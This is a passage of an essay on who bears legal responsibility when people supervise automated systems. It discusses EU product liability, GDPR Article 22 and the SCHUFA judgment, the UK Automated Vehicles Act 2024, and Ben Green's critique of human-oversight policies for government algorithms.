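One of those laws is the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. If a defective product and another person's carelessness together cause an injury, that person's carelessness does not reduce the maker's liability to the victim. In a case like Benavides, where the jury put total losses at about $129 million, a maker found liable under this rule would owe the victims the full amount and could try to recover part of it from the driver. In Florida, Tesla owed only 33 percent of those losses, plus punitive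 damages. The European rule protects victims when the driver can't pay, but it can leave a company paying the full amount for a crash that was mostly someone else's fault.

### Decisions in which the human role is nominal

A company may claim that a person makes its decisions when that person only approves a machine's output. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, addresses this problem. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

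An organisation may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Under official guidance, Article 22 still applies if the human role is only a token one, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

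The EU's highest court extended this protection in a 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan because of her score, she asked SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated the score and to delete some of her data. SCHUFA gave only general information, arguing that the lender had made the decision.

The court saw that this argument would leave a gap in the law. SCHUFA could say it only supplied a score, while the lender could say its staff made the decision. The lender might also know too little about the score to explain it. The court therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

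This puts responsibility on the organisation that has the information. A loan officer who sees only a credit score cannot tell whether it reflects someone else's unpaid bill, while SCHUFA can check its own records.

However, it can be hard to establish how strongly someone draws on a score. Suppose a bank's staff approve only 10 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. They may have followed the scores without checking, or they may have checked each applicant and found that the scores were usually right. To tell which, a court would need to know how long the staff spent on each application, what else they looked at, and whether the 10 exceptions had anything in common.

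Article 22 also gives companies a reason to add a human reviewer, because the article doesn't cover decisions in which a human plays a meaningful role. The applicant then loses the article's specific right to contest the decision but keeps other legal rights. If the reviewer adds little, the applicant may be worse off than with a fully automated decision and a good appeal process.

### The UK's transfer of responsibility to the company

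The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a different approach. When an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is not responsible for how it drives. The rules work in stages:

1. The government authorises a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. The safety standard must be at least that of careful and competent human drivers.
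2. A company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, becomes the "authorised self-driving entity" and takes responsibility for how the car drives.
3. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge". They cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving if the car commits them, but they remain responsible for things like insurance.
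4. If the car needs the person to drive, it must warn them and give them enough time to take over. They become responsible again once they take control or that time runs out.

For cars with no user-in-charge, such as driverless taxis, a licensed operator takes on duties such as dealing with breakdowns. If an authorised company's cars drive badly, regulators can fine the company or suspend its authorisation. Companies and their senior managers can also be prosecuted for withholding safety information or giving false information about safety. A separate law from 2018 makes the car's insurer compensate victims first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault, so an injured person does not have to prove a software defect.

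This approach fits the evidence on supervisors well, because nobody has to catch rare errors in a car they are not driving. The company has the crash data, can change the software, and has months to do so.

The handover is the weakest point. At 70 miles per hour, a car covers about 310 metres in ten seconds. Ten seconds may be enough for someone who was looking out of the window, but not for someone who was asleep. The law therefore requires the car to respond safely if nobody takes over, for example by stopping. Whether the handover is fair will depend on how much time regulators require and whether they test it with distracted people.

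The Act does not help people who supervise less capable systems. Autopilot needs a driver who watches the road, so someone in McGee's position would still be the driver under British law, as would a safety operator like Vasquez. The Act does allow the government to ban misleading marketing of such cars. This addresses a problem raised in the Benavides case, where the court noted a Tesla commercial claiming that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", though there was no evidence that McGee had seen it. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so no court has yet tested how it divides responsibility.

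### Do oversight rules protect flawed systems?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that many oversight rules do more harm than good. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies from around the world. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may overrule the algorithm, and others require meaningful human involvement.

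Green first objects that people cannot do what these policies expect. They often fail to recognise an algorithm's mistakes, and they override correct advice as well as wrong advice. He also objects that the policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable. A government can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. If that decision is wrong, the government can blame the official.

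Suppose a benefits agency buys software to detect fraud, and 300 of every 1,000 people it flags are innocent. Critics object, so the agency requires a caseworker to approve each case. The caseworker has ten minutes per case and cannot see why the software flagged someone. If the caseworker clears 60 of the innocent people, the other 240 still lose their benefits. The agency can now describe these outcomes as human decisions, although it chose the software, the time limit and what the caseworker could see.

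American courts have accepted similar safeguards. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a program's prediction of whether a defendant would commit another crime, as long as the prediction did not determine the sentence and came with written warnings about the program's limits. Because these warnings cover only the program's general limits, the judge still has to work out whether the prediction is wrong about a particular defendant.

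Green proposes replacing human oversight of individual decisions with "institutional oversight" of the decision to use an algorithm. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the job. If it planned to rely on human overseers, it would also need evidence that people can do what it expects of them. The public could then review the agency's justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after a democratic body approved it.

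The agency could run a trial of the fraud software in which caseworkers review cases whose correct outcome is already known. If they cleared only 60 of 300 innocent people, the agency would have to give them more time and information, improve the software or abandon the plan. Green's approach puts responsibility on the officials who have the power to make these choices and enough time to consider them.

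Green's first objection is too strong as a general claim. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, people improved on an algorithm when they saw only the cases it was unsure about. But this supports his demand for evidence, since an agency can't know in advance whether its own staff will help. His second objection is harder to test. Green shows that oversight policies can give governments an excuse for using an algorithm, but it is unclear how often they would have abandoned it without that excuse.

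His alternative also has weaknesses. Trials cost money, and a result may no longer hold after a software update. A trial with a few hundred known cases may not include a rare failure. Elected officials may approve a popular system that treats a small minority badly, and that minority would still need a way to challenge individual decisions.

### The case for keeping the rules

The strongest reason to keep some human role is that it lets people contest decisions. A person who loses a benefit because the agency recorded their income incorrectly needs someone who can look at a payslip and reverse the decision. An official who hears appeals is more likely to have the time, information and power to do this than one who must approve every case. The GDPR's right to human intervention therefore suits this purpose better than a rule that someone must approve every decision.

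Another reason is dignity. Many people believe that an institution should not imprison someone or take away their child unless a person has listened to them and is willing to defend the decision. This is a good argument for a real hearing, but not for a nominal one. An official who approves a machine's recommendation in ten seconds has not listened to anyone, and telling the person affected that a human decided their case is misleading.

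Green's demand for evidence fits both reasons, as long as the evidence matches the purpose of the human role. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that lawmakers often require a human without deciding what the human is for. They point out that the human might be there to correct errors, explain a decision, protect a person's dignity or take responsibility, and that someone who is good at one of these jobs may be bad at another. An agency that wants a reviewer to catch errors should measure how many the reviewer catches. If it wants to offer a fair hearing, it should check whether people can get one promptly and whether the official can change the outcome.

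Existing rules also give people a legal basis for challenging bad systems while lawmakers write better ones. The SCHUFA judgment began with a woman who had been refused a loan. Without Article 22, she would have had a much weaker case against the company that produced her score.
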